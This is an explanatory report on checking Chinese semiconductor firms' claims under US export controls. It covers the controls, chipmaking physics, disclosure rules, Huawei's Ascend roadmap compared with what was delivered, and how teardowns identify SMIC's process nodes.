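# Verifying Chinese firms' disclosed semiconductor progress under export controls

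## The controls, the firms and how an AI chip is made

Since 2019 the United States has restricted what Chinese companies can buy to design, manufacture and run advanced computer chips. The first rules targeted Huawei, a Shenzhen-based maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and chips. Later rules apply to the whole country, and the items they restrict range from factory machinery to computing time rented abroad. Over the same period, Chinese firms have announced new generations of manufacturing technology, faster AI chips and domestic substitutes for foreign parts. Outsiders who want to know how much of this is true have to start with the firms' own disclosures and find a way to check them.

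The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets the export controls, the oldest of which here is the Entity List. When the Department of Commerce (2019) announced Huawei's listing, it explained that selling or transferring American technology to a listed company requires a licence, which the Bureau may refuse. Some sales are still allowed. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a Reuters count of 113 licences, worth $61 billion, that the department granted to Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021.

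### Design

An AI chip starts as a design for billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon does this design work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put Huawei and 68 affiliates, including HiSilicon, on the list from 16 May 2019, with a presumption that the Bureau would deny licences.

Engineers cannot lay out a modern chip by hand, so they depend on electronic design automation, software that places the circuits and checks that they will work. According to CSIS, only American companies had mature software for 7 nm chips in 2023, and since 2020 they had been unable to renew Huawei's licences or send it updates. (A label such as "7 nm" names a generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, and no longer matches any measured length.) Huawei announced in March 2023 that it had its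 own tools for the older 14 nm generation, a claim that nobody outside the company had verified. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely used pirated American software to design its 7 nm phone chip of that year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) specified that a licence key falls under the same control as the software it unlocks.

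### The foundry

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. It prints many copies of the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, which is then sawn into pieces called dies, each with one copy. The yield is the share of dies that work.

TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, used to make HiSilicon's chips. Huawei's listing did not stop that trade at first, because American jurisdiction did not extend to most chips made abroad. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) widened the foreign-produced direct product rule, under which American law can cover items made abroad with American technology, software or tools. TSMC's factories relied heavily on American machines. Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) reports that the company took no new Huawei orders after May. Caixin's *TSMC Won't Sell Chips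 to Huawei in Fourth Quarter* (2020) cites TSMC's president as giving 15 September as the day shipments ended.

The May rule still allowed Huawei to buy chips that HiSilicon had not designed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) ended this from 17 August 2020 by applying the control to any transaction in which a listed Huawei company takes part, whoever designed the chip. CSIS reports that Huawei legally bought chips on an enormous scale in the months between the two rules. A foreign part found in a later Huawei product may therefore be old stock rather than evidence of a recent breach.

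After losing access to TSMC, Huawei turned to SMIC, China's most advanced foundry for logic (computing) chips. The US added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, on looser terms than Huawei. The presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and the Bureau would judge everything else case by case. Very little factory equipment is used only for those chips. Industry sources told CSIS that an older node and a newer one can sometimes share more than 90 percent of their tools, so the listing definitely blocked almost nothing except the most advanced lithography machine.

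The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) kept the company listings and added restrictions on China as a whole. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's summary, lists the dates the restrictions took effect: 7 October 2022 for chipmaking tools, 12 October for help from American citizens and companies to certain Chinese chip factories, and 21 October for advanced chips. A rule in October 2023 added more types of tool, and the Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their export rules that year.

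### Printing fine patterns without EUV

Lithography is the step that prints the pattern. A machine shines light through a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material, and chemicals then etch the exposed pattern into the layer below. The finest pattern that one exposure can print follows roughly from a formula:

half-pitch ≈ k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ covers the other parts of the process that engineers can improve. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and can reach a half-pitch of about 40 nm with the best lenses, which have an NA of 1.35, and a k₁ of 0.28, which is close to the practical limit. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and reach about 16 nm, even with a smaller NA of 0.33 and a less demanding k₁ of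 0.4. The finest wires in a 7 nm-class chip need a half-pitch of around 20 nm, which a single EUV exposure can print but which is far too fine for a single DUV exposure.

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies complete EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it ship them to China. So SMIC has to use multipatterning, which splits a fine layer into two or more coarser patterns and prints them one after another, each offset so that its lines fall into the gaps left by the last. Multipatterning can produce 7 nm chips. TSMC was mass-producing them without EUV by 2018, and CSIS dates SMIC's first 7 nm sales, of simple chips for mining cryptocurrency, to July 2022 at the latest. An announcement of 7 nm production from SMIC is therefore no reason to suspect a hidden EUV machine.

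Each extra pass needs its own mask and its own round of coating, exposure and etching, and it uses time on a lithography machine that could have been printing another wafer. The passes must line up to within a few nanometres, or wires end up too close together or miss their connections. Each added step also increases the chance that a stray particle will cause a defect.

How much a few more defects hurt depends on the size of the die. In the simplest model defects land at random, and the yield is

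Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Take a die of 400 mm² and, purely for illustration, 0.1 defects per square centimetre: 67 percent of the dies work. If the defect density doubles, 45 percent do. For a die of 665 mm² the same doubling cuts the yield from 51 percent to 26. These areas are close to those of the compute dies in two Huawei AI chips, the Ascend 950 of 2026 and the Ascend 910C of 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. It thinks Huawei probably shrank the die to protect yield, because many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC and the 950 depends far more on SMIC. The formula is somewhat too harsh on real products, since designers build in spare circuits and can switch off a broken part and sell the rest.

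A microscope can show the pattern on a finished die but not SMIC's actual defect density, because one working die gives no information about how many neighbouring dies failed.

### Memory and the package

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up the transfer by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor, with thousands of very short connections between the two. Suppose a language model fills 100 GB of memory, and the chip must read all of it to produce each new word for a single user. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which Epoch AI believes uses a cheaper, slower memory than HBM, moves 1.6 TB per second, so it could produce at most 16 words a second. The 950DT has the same compute die but uses HBM and moves 4 TB per second, so it could produce at most 40.

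The most important foreign suppliers here are Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is still expanding its HBM production, and Epoch AI regards memory as the main limit on how many AI chips Huawei can make in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security controlled HBM in the December 2024 rule that also covered software keys. The rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters did not have to comply with its HBM provisions until 31 December. Until then, Huawei could stockpile Korean HBM, as it had earlier stockpiled processors. SK Hynix has said it stopped doing business with Huawei after the American sanctions, yet its memory chips were in the Mate 60 Pro, the phone Huawei launched in August 2023.

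Packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that holds only wiring, and seals the assembly into a package, which is what people usually mean by "chip". Lithography machines cannot print a die much larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several dies in one package. The 910C and the 950 each have two. A packaging fault is expensive because it can waste working dies and memory.

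Under due-diligence rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025, a foundry or packaging company must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip, unless it can show otherwise. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the Bureau narrowed the ways of showing otherwise in November 2026. Such rules address a concrete worry, since a teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

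### The data centre

The finished package is an accelerator, a processor specialised in the arithmetic of AI models. The American company Nvidia dominates the market. In China, Huawei sells the Ascend line, and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, sells competing products. The large buyers include Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company that also designs its own accelerators, and Tencent, which owns WeChat and runs a large cloud business. They install thousands of accelerators. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks to work as one system.

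The October 2022 rule barred Nvidia's best accelerators from China by banning chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia soon had two versions, the A800 and H800, that stayed below the link-speed limit, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts. It made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100 chips, which slowed their links but left their processing power intact. On 25 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which reset the limits to cover both models.

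Policy then loosened for somewhat older chips. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, from 15 January 2026, for exports to China of chips no more powerful than about Nvidia's H200. The limit is partly a ceiling of 21,000 on "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, scores roughly 16,000, and Huawei's Ascend 950DT about half that. As one condition of export, an independent American laboratory must test the chips and confirm the specifications in the licence application before they leave the country. The rule does not require such a test for chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes.

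The newest rule covers computing power that Chinese companies use remotely, without importing anything. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presents it as a way to stop firms getting round the export rules through data centres in third countries ("super intelligence" is its term for AI). Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance (about 750 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or their subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, and some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of past arrangements are open to challenge. The rule also requires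 licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

### Who answers to whom

A company's legal position affects what it can buy, and a stock-exchange listing affects what it has to publish.

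| Firm | Main American restriction | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, with HiSilicon | Entity List since May 2019; direct product rule since 2020 | Not listed; owned by employees |
| SMIC | Entity List since December 2020; country-wide tool rules | Hong Kong and Shanghai |
| CXMT | Country-wide tool rules | Applied to list in Shanghai in December 2025 |
| Cambricon | Entity List since December 2022 | Shanghai |
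| Alibaba | Country-wide chip rules; remote-access rule | New York and Hong Kong |
| Tencent | Country-wide chip rules; remote-access rule | Hong Kong |
| TSMC | Needs licences to supply Huawei and to sell advanced AI chips to China | Taipei and New York |
| Samsung, SK Hynix | Need licences to sell controlled HBM to China | Seoul |

Huawei discloses the most about Chinese AI chips, but it is not listed on any stock exchange and has no public shareholders to answer to. Its products are on sale, though, so a laboratory can obtain one, cut it open and measure it. Engineers can also run a chip on a real task and compare the result with the specification. Outsiders can check production figures against the supplies of memory and wafers that the claimed number of chips would have required, and they can check listed companies' spending against audited accounts. They have much less to examine for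 other claims, such as a foundry's yield or the performance of a chip due in 2030.

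## What firms disclose and what they leave out

A disclosure is anything a firm deliberately makes public about itself, from audited accounts to a slide at a product launch. News stories tend to mix disclosures with leaks from people the firm did not authorise to speak and with outside analysts' own estimates.

The available prices for Huawei's Ascend 950DT are all leaks or estimates, so Huawei has no published figure to correct if they are wrong. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which two unnamed people put the price above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), up 20 to 50 percent in two months. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story from a week later, puts the increase at 60 percent. Epoch AI found no authoritative price and assumed about $20,000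 in its calculations.

Some disclosures look like leaks. The Bloomberg story quotes Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, speaking to new employees at an internal meeting. But *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the minutes appeared on Xinsheng Community, Huawei's own staff forum. Huawei let the public read them, so they are better treated as a company statement than as a leak.

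### What a false statement costs

The penalty for an inaccurate disclosure depends on where a firm makes it. Under China's Securities Law, a listed company whose filings contain false statements or major omissions faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, and investors who lost money can sue. If a company has sold shares to the public using a false prospectus, the fine is much larger, at 10 to 100 percent of the sum raised. Audited accounts have an extra safeguard because the accounting firm that signs them can also be punished.

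Nobody fines a company for a mistaken technical paper, but specialists read it and may try to reproduce the result. A customer who buys a card advertised with 112 GB of memory can check that specification and demand a refund if it is wrong. A roadmap describes products that don't exist yet, and the firm can revise it at the next conference. Remarks to the press are even easier to change, because a spokesperson can issue a clarification the next day.

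The documents that carry the heaviest penalties for false statements mostly cover finances. Most of what outsiders want to know about the technology is in specifications, roadmaps and speeches, which carry lighter penalties.

### What listed firms have to file

SMIC and Cambricon must publish regular financial reports, with audited accounts once a year. These cover revenue, profit, inventories, research spending and capital expenditure, and SMIC also reports its total manufacturing capacity and how much of it is in use. CXMT came under stricter requirements when it applied to list in Shanghai. A prospectus must contain several years of audited accounts and describe the company's products, capacity, main customers and suppliers, and plans for the money it raises. The exchange also sends the applicant written questions, and the answers become public.

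Chinese firms often leave out the names of their largest customers and suppliers. Their annual reports must give the combined share of sales that goes to the five largest customers, and the equivalent for suppliers, but in most cases companies can choose whether to name them. Cambricon's report for 2024 attributes about 79 percent of its revenue to a single customer without identifying it. Investors can see from this that the company would be in trouble if one buyer left, but the figure is little help in working out where Cambricon's chips are installed.

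The China Securities Regulatory Commission's provisions on deferring and exempting disclosure, in force since July 2025, set out when a company can withhold information. A company must not disclose state secrets. It may withhold commercial secrets, including core technology whose release could lead to unfair competition, and business information whose release could seriously harm the company, its customers or its suppliers. It can replace a name with a code, merge several figures into one or leave out the sensitive detail. It must keep a record of what it withheld and report it to the regulator, so Chinese officials may know a good deal that shareholders do not.

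A company that withholds information under the exemption for commercial secrets must publish it once it leaks or rumours circulate in the market. The provisions also forbid companies from promoting their business by hinting that their work is secret.

Until the end of 2021, SMIC's quarterly results divided wafer revenue by process node, a breakdown that would be useful today. In late 2019, SMIC listed 14 nm, then its most advanced node, separately at about 1 percent. During 2020 it merged that line with the one for 28 nm, and by the last quarter of 2021 the combined line had reached 18.6 percent. In its results for the first quarter of 2022, SMIC replaced the breakdown by node with one by wafer diameter, which is a poor substitute because the company makes both its 7 nm chips and much older designs on 12-inch wafers.

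SMIC stopped breaking out its revenue by process node in the same year that its first 7 nm chips came to light, so readers can no longer find its advanced-node revenue in its accounts. SMIC had been on the Entity List for more than a year by then, and a visible revenue line for its most advanced chips would have drawn attention in Washington. Avoiding that attention is a plausible motive, but this is an inference from the timing.

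### What Huawei publishes by choice

Huawei is unlisted, but it sells bonds in China, where bond investors expect financial statements, and it publishes an annual report with audited accounts. According to 华尔街见闻, the accounts show 2025 revenue of 880.9 billion yuan, including 375.0 billion from telecoms and computing infrastructure, 344.5 billion from consumer devices and 32.2 billion from cloud services. None of these divisions corresponds to Ascend chips, so the audited figures cannot confirm claims about how many Huawei sold.

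Huawei sometimes discloses a lot of engineering detail. It has published the technical specifications of UnifiedBus 2.0, the system of links through which its chips exchange data. It has a commercial reason to do so, since other companies need the specifications to build compatible equipment. Huawei's most closely watched disclosures, though, are the keynote speeches at its annual conference, where it decides which figures to give and which to leave out.

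### The 2025 roadmap against events

Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, presented a plan for the company's Ascend chips at a conference in September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025) calls it Huawei's first official long-range plan for the chips. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) gave a launch quarter for each of four chips and two "SuperPoDs", Huawei's name for large groups of accelerators linked to work as one computer. More than a year later, the launch quarters for two of the chips have arrived.

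| Product | Promise in September 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | Kept: launch on 20 March 2026, on a card with less memory than the roadmap figure |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Apparently kept: a cluster was running in mid-November |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Up to 8,192 chips, fourth quarter of 2026 | Partly kept: 1,024-chip version in service |
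| Ascend 960 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Not due; new dates are first quarter of 2027 (960DT) and third quarter (960PR) |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | Up to 15,488 chips, fourth quarter of 2027 | Not due; now 4,096 chips, from third quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | Not due; Huawei now gives only the year |

TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) reports that Huawei launched the 950PR on 20 March at a conference for its business partners. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) says Huawei kept its promise but did not say exactly when customers could get the product. According to Epoch AI, the chip was in mass production during that quarter, so it seems fair to count the date as met.

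The specification changed between the roadmap and the launch. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the 950PR on the roadmap with 128 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second. The Atlas 350, the accelerator card that Huawei launched with the chip, has 112 GB and 1.4 TB per second. Both figures are exactly seven-eighths of the originals, as one would expect if an eighth of the memory were missing or switched off. Peak throughput in FP4, a format that stores each number in 4 bits, is also lower, at 1.56 quadrillion operations per second instead of 2 quadrillion. Chip companies often sell cut-down versions of a chip, so this doesn't prove that the 950PR fell short of its design. But an estimate of the computing power of Atlas 350 cards will be 28 percent too high if it uses the roadmap's FP4 figure.

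The best evidence for the 950DT is a data centre in a southern Chinese coastal city. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian article dated 20 November, cites the South China Morning Post as reporting that the first cluster built on the chip had begun operating the week before. So the 950DT is in use outside the laboratory and arrived in the promised quarter. The cluster doesn't establish that Huawei can make the chip in quantity, because the whole project cost 1 billion yuan, enough for at most 4,000 cards at the leaked price even if all of it went on cards. Huawei is also a partner in the project, so this isn't quite delivery to an independent customer.

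The 950DT's memory capacity is also in some doubt. Xu promised 144 GB, but Epoch AI assumes in its production estimate for 2026 that most of these chips will be a 96 GB variant. A buyer's invoice or a teardown could show how much memory the chips have.

#### Smaller systems, earlier dates

The SuperPoDs have changed more than the chips have. Xu described an Atlas 950 with up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets. According to 华尔街见闻, the machine Huawei first exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that the cloud service, scheduled for 30 September in China and 30 November abroad, also uses a 1,024-card system. The system in service is one-eighth of the size Xu described, though he did say "up to" and the fourth quarter has a few weeks left.

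The memory figures for the two sizes are not comparable either. Xu's 1,152 TB for the full system works out at 144 GB per chip, the amount he promised for the 950DT. TechNode gives the smaller system 256 TB of "globally addressable memory", or 256 GB per card. That is more than the roadmap lists for any 950 chip, so the total must include memory elsewhere in the system, perhaps attached to its CPUs. Comparing the two totals directly would wrongly suggest that Huawei had greatly increased the memory on each chip.

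In September 2026 Huawei announced that its next generation of AI chips was ahead of schedule. 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, an account of that year's keynote, reports that the 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early. The original roadmap gave one date for the 960 and did not distinguish the two versions. 杨 uses a word that means "ready" for the new dates, while AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei will launch the chips then. The difference will matter in judging whether Huawei met its schedule, because a chip can be ready for customers to test months before they can buy it in bulk.

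At the same keynote, Huawei cut the size of the 960 SuperPoD. The 2025 version was to link up to 15,488 chips and deliver 30 quintillion operations per second in FP8, an 8-bit format. The 2026 version links 4,096 chips and delivers 8 quintillion. 李 (2026), in *华为发布业内首个基于NPO的超节点昇腾960超节点，明年三季度上市*, describes it as currently the largest SuperPoD in the industry. If that is right, the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 was not yet on the market in September. Huawei may have good engineering reasons for preferring smaller units, and it can still join many of them into a cluster, but the product due to arrive ahead of schedule is about a quarter of the size first announced.

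Huawei's dates for later chips have become vaguer. Xu gave the fourth quarter of 2028 for the 970. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives only 2028 for the 970 and lists a new chip, the 980, for 2029.

That story also shows how easily a planned product can be reported as a finished one. It dates the Atlas 950's rollout to "late last year", and an analyst it quotes concludes that Huawei managed the upgrade to the 960 in just a year. In late 2025 Huawei had only announced the Atlas 950, and the 960 system won't go on sale until the second half of 2027.

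Accounts of the 2026 keynote also conflict on a delivery figure. 杨 reports that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs based on the older 910C chip, and that the 950 SuperPoD had entered large-scale commercial use. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) attributes the 1,000 systems to the 950. At 1,024 chips per system, that would require over a million 950 chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in all of 2026. The 910C version is much more plausible, especially because Xu had already reported more than 300 of those systems a year earlier.

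### The 381 chips

Huawei says it designed and mass-produced 381 chips in six years, but nobody outside the company can verify the number.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as one chip. A large AI processor and a tiny chip that regulates a phone's power might each count as one, and a revised version of an old design might count again. "Mass-produced" could mean ten thousand copies or ten million. An outsider using slightly different rules might count 250 or 500 chips, and neither total would show that Huawei had said anything false.

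Teardowns don't help much in verifying the total number of Huawei chips. Each one can add a few parts to a list, but the list gives only a minimum, because Huawei also puts chips into network equipment that laboratories rarely buy, and failing to find a chip doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. Even a confirmed total would reveal little about how advanced the chips are, because a simple part made on a 20-year-old process counts as much as an Ascend 950. The total works out to more than one new chip a week, so most of them are presumably fairly simple.

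Huawei's statement that "the 950PR will be available in the first quarter of 2026" is far more useful because it names a product and a deadline. An outsider could have checked on 1 April 2026 whether Huawei had missed it.

### What is regularly missing

Xu's presentation of the four Ascend chips covers computing speed, number formats, bandwidth and launch dates, but does not name the foundry or the process node. He did repeat a judgement from the year before that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time". This is easier to trust than most of the speech, since Huawei gains little by saying it. Epoch AI attributes both the 950 and the 960 to SMIC's N+3 process, the foundry's third generation of 7 nm-class manufacturing.

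Firms also leave out yield, a gap that analysts find much harder to fill. Without it, an outsider who knows how many wafers a factory processes still cannot tell how many working chips it makes or what each one costs to produce.

Huawei says a lot about the 950PR's memory but doesn't name the supplier. Xu called the memory type, HiBL 1.0, a "proprietary, low-cost HBM", but designing a memory chip is different from manufacturing it. Tom's Hardware says that the actual supplier is unknown, and Bloomberg's reporters found that Huawei had provided few production details. Some readers still took Xu's description to mean that Huawei doesn't depend on suppliers, and TrendForce cites a Chinese commentary that says Huawei now has full control over its most critical memory components.

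Epoch AI doubts that this memory is HBM, partly because a purported photograph of the 950PR shows the modules too far from the compute dies. It thinks they are probably closer to LPDDR, which is common in phones, and names CXMT as a possible source. This remains an estimate because the photograph is unconfirmed, though the chip's modest bandwidth also supports it.

For large systems, the missing figures concern the network. Xu gave the full Atlas 950 an interconnect bandwidth of 16.3 PB (million gigabytes) per second and compared it with the peak traffic of the entire internet. The figure is simply the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip's links:

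8,192 × 2 TB per second ≈ 16.4 PB per second

Huawei's headline figure of 16.3 PB per second is how much data the chips could exchange if every link ran at full speed and nothing got in the way. Whether the network can carry that much depends on the switches and cables between the cabinets. Engineers often describe this with the bisection bandwidth, the total capacity of the links between two equal halves of the machine. In a network with no bottleneck, all 4,096 chips in one half could send data to the other half at once, at a total of about 8.2 PB per second by Huawei's way of counting. If the designers saved money by installing only a quarter of the long-distance links, the total would be about 2 PB per second. The headline figure would be the same, but a model that needs constant communication between distant chips would run far more slowly. The public UnifiedBus specifications set the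 rules by which chips exchange data, but they don't show how many links a particular customer's machine has.

Delay is just as hard to compare. Xu claimed 2.1 microseconds for the new interconnect, while the 1,024-chip machine from July 2026 was rated at 3 microseconds for a round trip, according to 华尔街见闻. Xu did not specify whether his figure was for a round trip or one way. The machine's delay is over 40 percent longer than planned if he meant a round trip, but shorter than planned if he meant one way.

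Huawei's best evidence that SuperPoDs are worth building has a similar weakness. According to 杨's account of the 2026 keynote, building a 100,000-chip cluster from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips, instead of ordinary eight-chip servers, improves its use of computing power by 2.75 times. The figure comes from a simulation by a Huawei laboratory. To check it, an outsider would need to know which model the laboratory simulated and what it assumed about how the chips were connected and how often they failed.

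## Process nodes and how a teardown measures them

Huawei doesn't say which process node it uses for its chips, and SMIC had published no roadmap identifying its newest node when that node appeared in a Huawei phone in late 2025, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. Outsiders learned about the node from a teardown, in which analysts take a product apart and examine its chips under microscopes to find out who made them and how. TechInsights, a Canadian company that sells such analyses, has done this for a series of Huawei processors since 2023.

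### What "7 nm" means

The number in a node name once measured the length of the transistor's gate, which switches the current on and off. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*, engineers began to find other ways to improve chips around 2000, but the industry kept lowering the number. A transistor sold as 7 nm has a gate about 15 nm long.

The names kept a looser meaning for a while. Each number was about 0.7 times the one before (90, 65, 45, 32), and a square with sides 0.7 times as long has half the area, so a new name implied twice as many transistors in the same space. In *Let's clear up the node naming mess* (2017), Bohr, who worked for Intel, complained that some companies were moving to the next name even when density barely improved. Intel had a grievance because its "10 nm" cells were denser than TSMC's "7 nm" cells. Angstronomics'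 *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* uses the density measure Bohr proposed and gives 100 million transistors per square millimetre for Intel's densest cells and 91 million for TSMC's. TechInsights' *Nanometer Nonsense* points out that Samsung's 4LPX process has the same dimensions as its 5LPE, despite the smaller number in its name.

SMIC's own process names, N+1, N+2 and N+3, don't include a length. Analysts added the "7 nm" label, and they had to argue about it. An article on the industry site Design & Reuse notes that SMIC's first version had the same gate and wire spacing as TSMC's 10 nm process, and that its fins were further apart. But SMIC had made its circuit cells much shorter, as TSMC did only at 7 nm. Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* reports that TechInsights decided cell size mattered more and put the process in the 7 nm group. An analyst who gave more weight to spacing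 could have used the same measurements to call the chip 10 nm.

### The dimensions behind the label

In SMIC's transistors, current runs along a fin, a thin upright wall of silicon, and the gate straddles the fin. More than a dozen layers of metal wiring, numbered upwards from M0, lie above the transistors. Designers build most of a processor's logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits of equal height that fit together in rows.

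A laboratory can measure a chip's contacted gate pitch, cell height, fin pitch and metal pitch. The contacted gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, with room for an electrical contact in between, and it determines how wide a cell has to be. The cell height is the height of a row of cells. Fin pitch and metal pitch are the distances from one fin or wire to the next. Metal pitch differs from layer to layer, so a figure for it means little without the name of the layer.

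Engineers often give cell height in tracks, the number of M2 wires that would fit across the cell. *Leading Edge Logic Comparison* (Jones, 2018) defines the height as the number of tracks multiplied by the M2 pitch. A cell 228 nm high with an M2 pitch of 40 nm therefore has 5.7 tracks. A company can shrink its cells by moving the wires closer together or by using fewer of them. SMIC used fewer wires to get 7 nm-sized cells with 10 nm-sized spacing.

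### Taking the chip apart

The laboratory first has to get the die out of its package. A phone processor usually sits underneath its memory. In Huawei's Kirin 9030, the processor in the Mate 80 phones, the memory package is on top, followed by a thin layer of wiring, the processor die and the base that connects it to the circuit board. The analysts lift off the memory and then remove the material around the die, often with acid, until the silicon is bare.

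Next they read the markings. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* identifies the processor of the 2023 Mate 60 Pro by the code Hi36A0 GFCV120. The following year's Kirin 9020 carried the similar codes Hi36C0 and GFCV110, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Kirin 9020 continues to use SMIC 7nm process*. Markings help tell one design from another and sometimes give a date, but they are weak evidence of the process because a manufacturer can print anything on a package.

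A photograph of the die gives its area and shows where the processor cores, memory and other blocks are. This was useful in 2023 for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) reported that Huawei's specifications for the phone covered satellite calls but gave no information about the processor's power. The processor might have been old stock from TSMC. TechInsights measured the die at 107 mm², compared with 105 mm² for the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made, and concluded from other features on the die that SMIC had made it.

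An ordinary microscope can't resolve the transistors, because they are much smaller than the wavelength of visible light. To image them, the laboratory cuts a slice of the chip thin enough for an electron beam to pass through. One cut across the fins shows their spacing, the cell height and the even-numbered metal layers. A second cut at right angles shows the gate pitch and the odd-numbered layers.

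The most detailed images cover only a few hundred nanometres of a die that is several millimetres across, so it is easy to photograph the wrong part. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) describe in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* how their team at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, looked for a second type of logic cell in the Kirin 9030's graphics processor. They found rows with alternating groups of three and five fins, which would be a very odd design for logic. X-ray analysis of the chemical elements showed that they had cut into a block of memory beside the logic.

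The last step is to compare the dimensions with those of known processes. Within about a day, TechInsights had first results for the Mate 60 Pro that placed its chip between SMIC's 14 nm process and other companies' 5 nm. Measurements of the gates, fins and lowest wires then narrowed this to 7 nm, and TechInsights identified the process as N+2. Later chips were easier to identify because TechInsights could compare them with an N+2 sample. It found that the Kirin 9020 had the same minimum features and critical dimensions as the 2023 chip. Huawei's newest phone processor needs two identifications. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that it has an N+3 die bonded to an N+2 die, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

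### The rumoured 5 nm laptop chip

In May 2025 Huawei launched the MateBook Fold, a laptop with a new processor called the Kirin X90. Rumours spread that SMIC had made the chip with a breakthrough 5 nm process. In June, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) showed that SMIC had used N+2, the same process as in the phone from almost two years earlier.

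Huawei had never stated a node, so it had neither made a false claim nor broken a promise. Other people had spread a more exciting rumour about the node, and Huawei benefited from it without taking responsibility for it.

TechInsights also inferred that SMIC had probably not yet achieved a 5 nm-equivalent process that it could run at scale. This inference is weaker than the finding about the X90 itself, because a teardown can prove that a process exists, but finding an old process in one product is poor evidence that the manufacturer has nothing better. Companies choose a process long before a chip goes on sale, and they may keep one product on an older process while they prepare another for a newer one. Less than six months later, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported the newer process in the Kirin 9030.

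### The Kirin 9030 and its control

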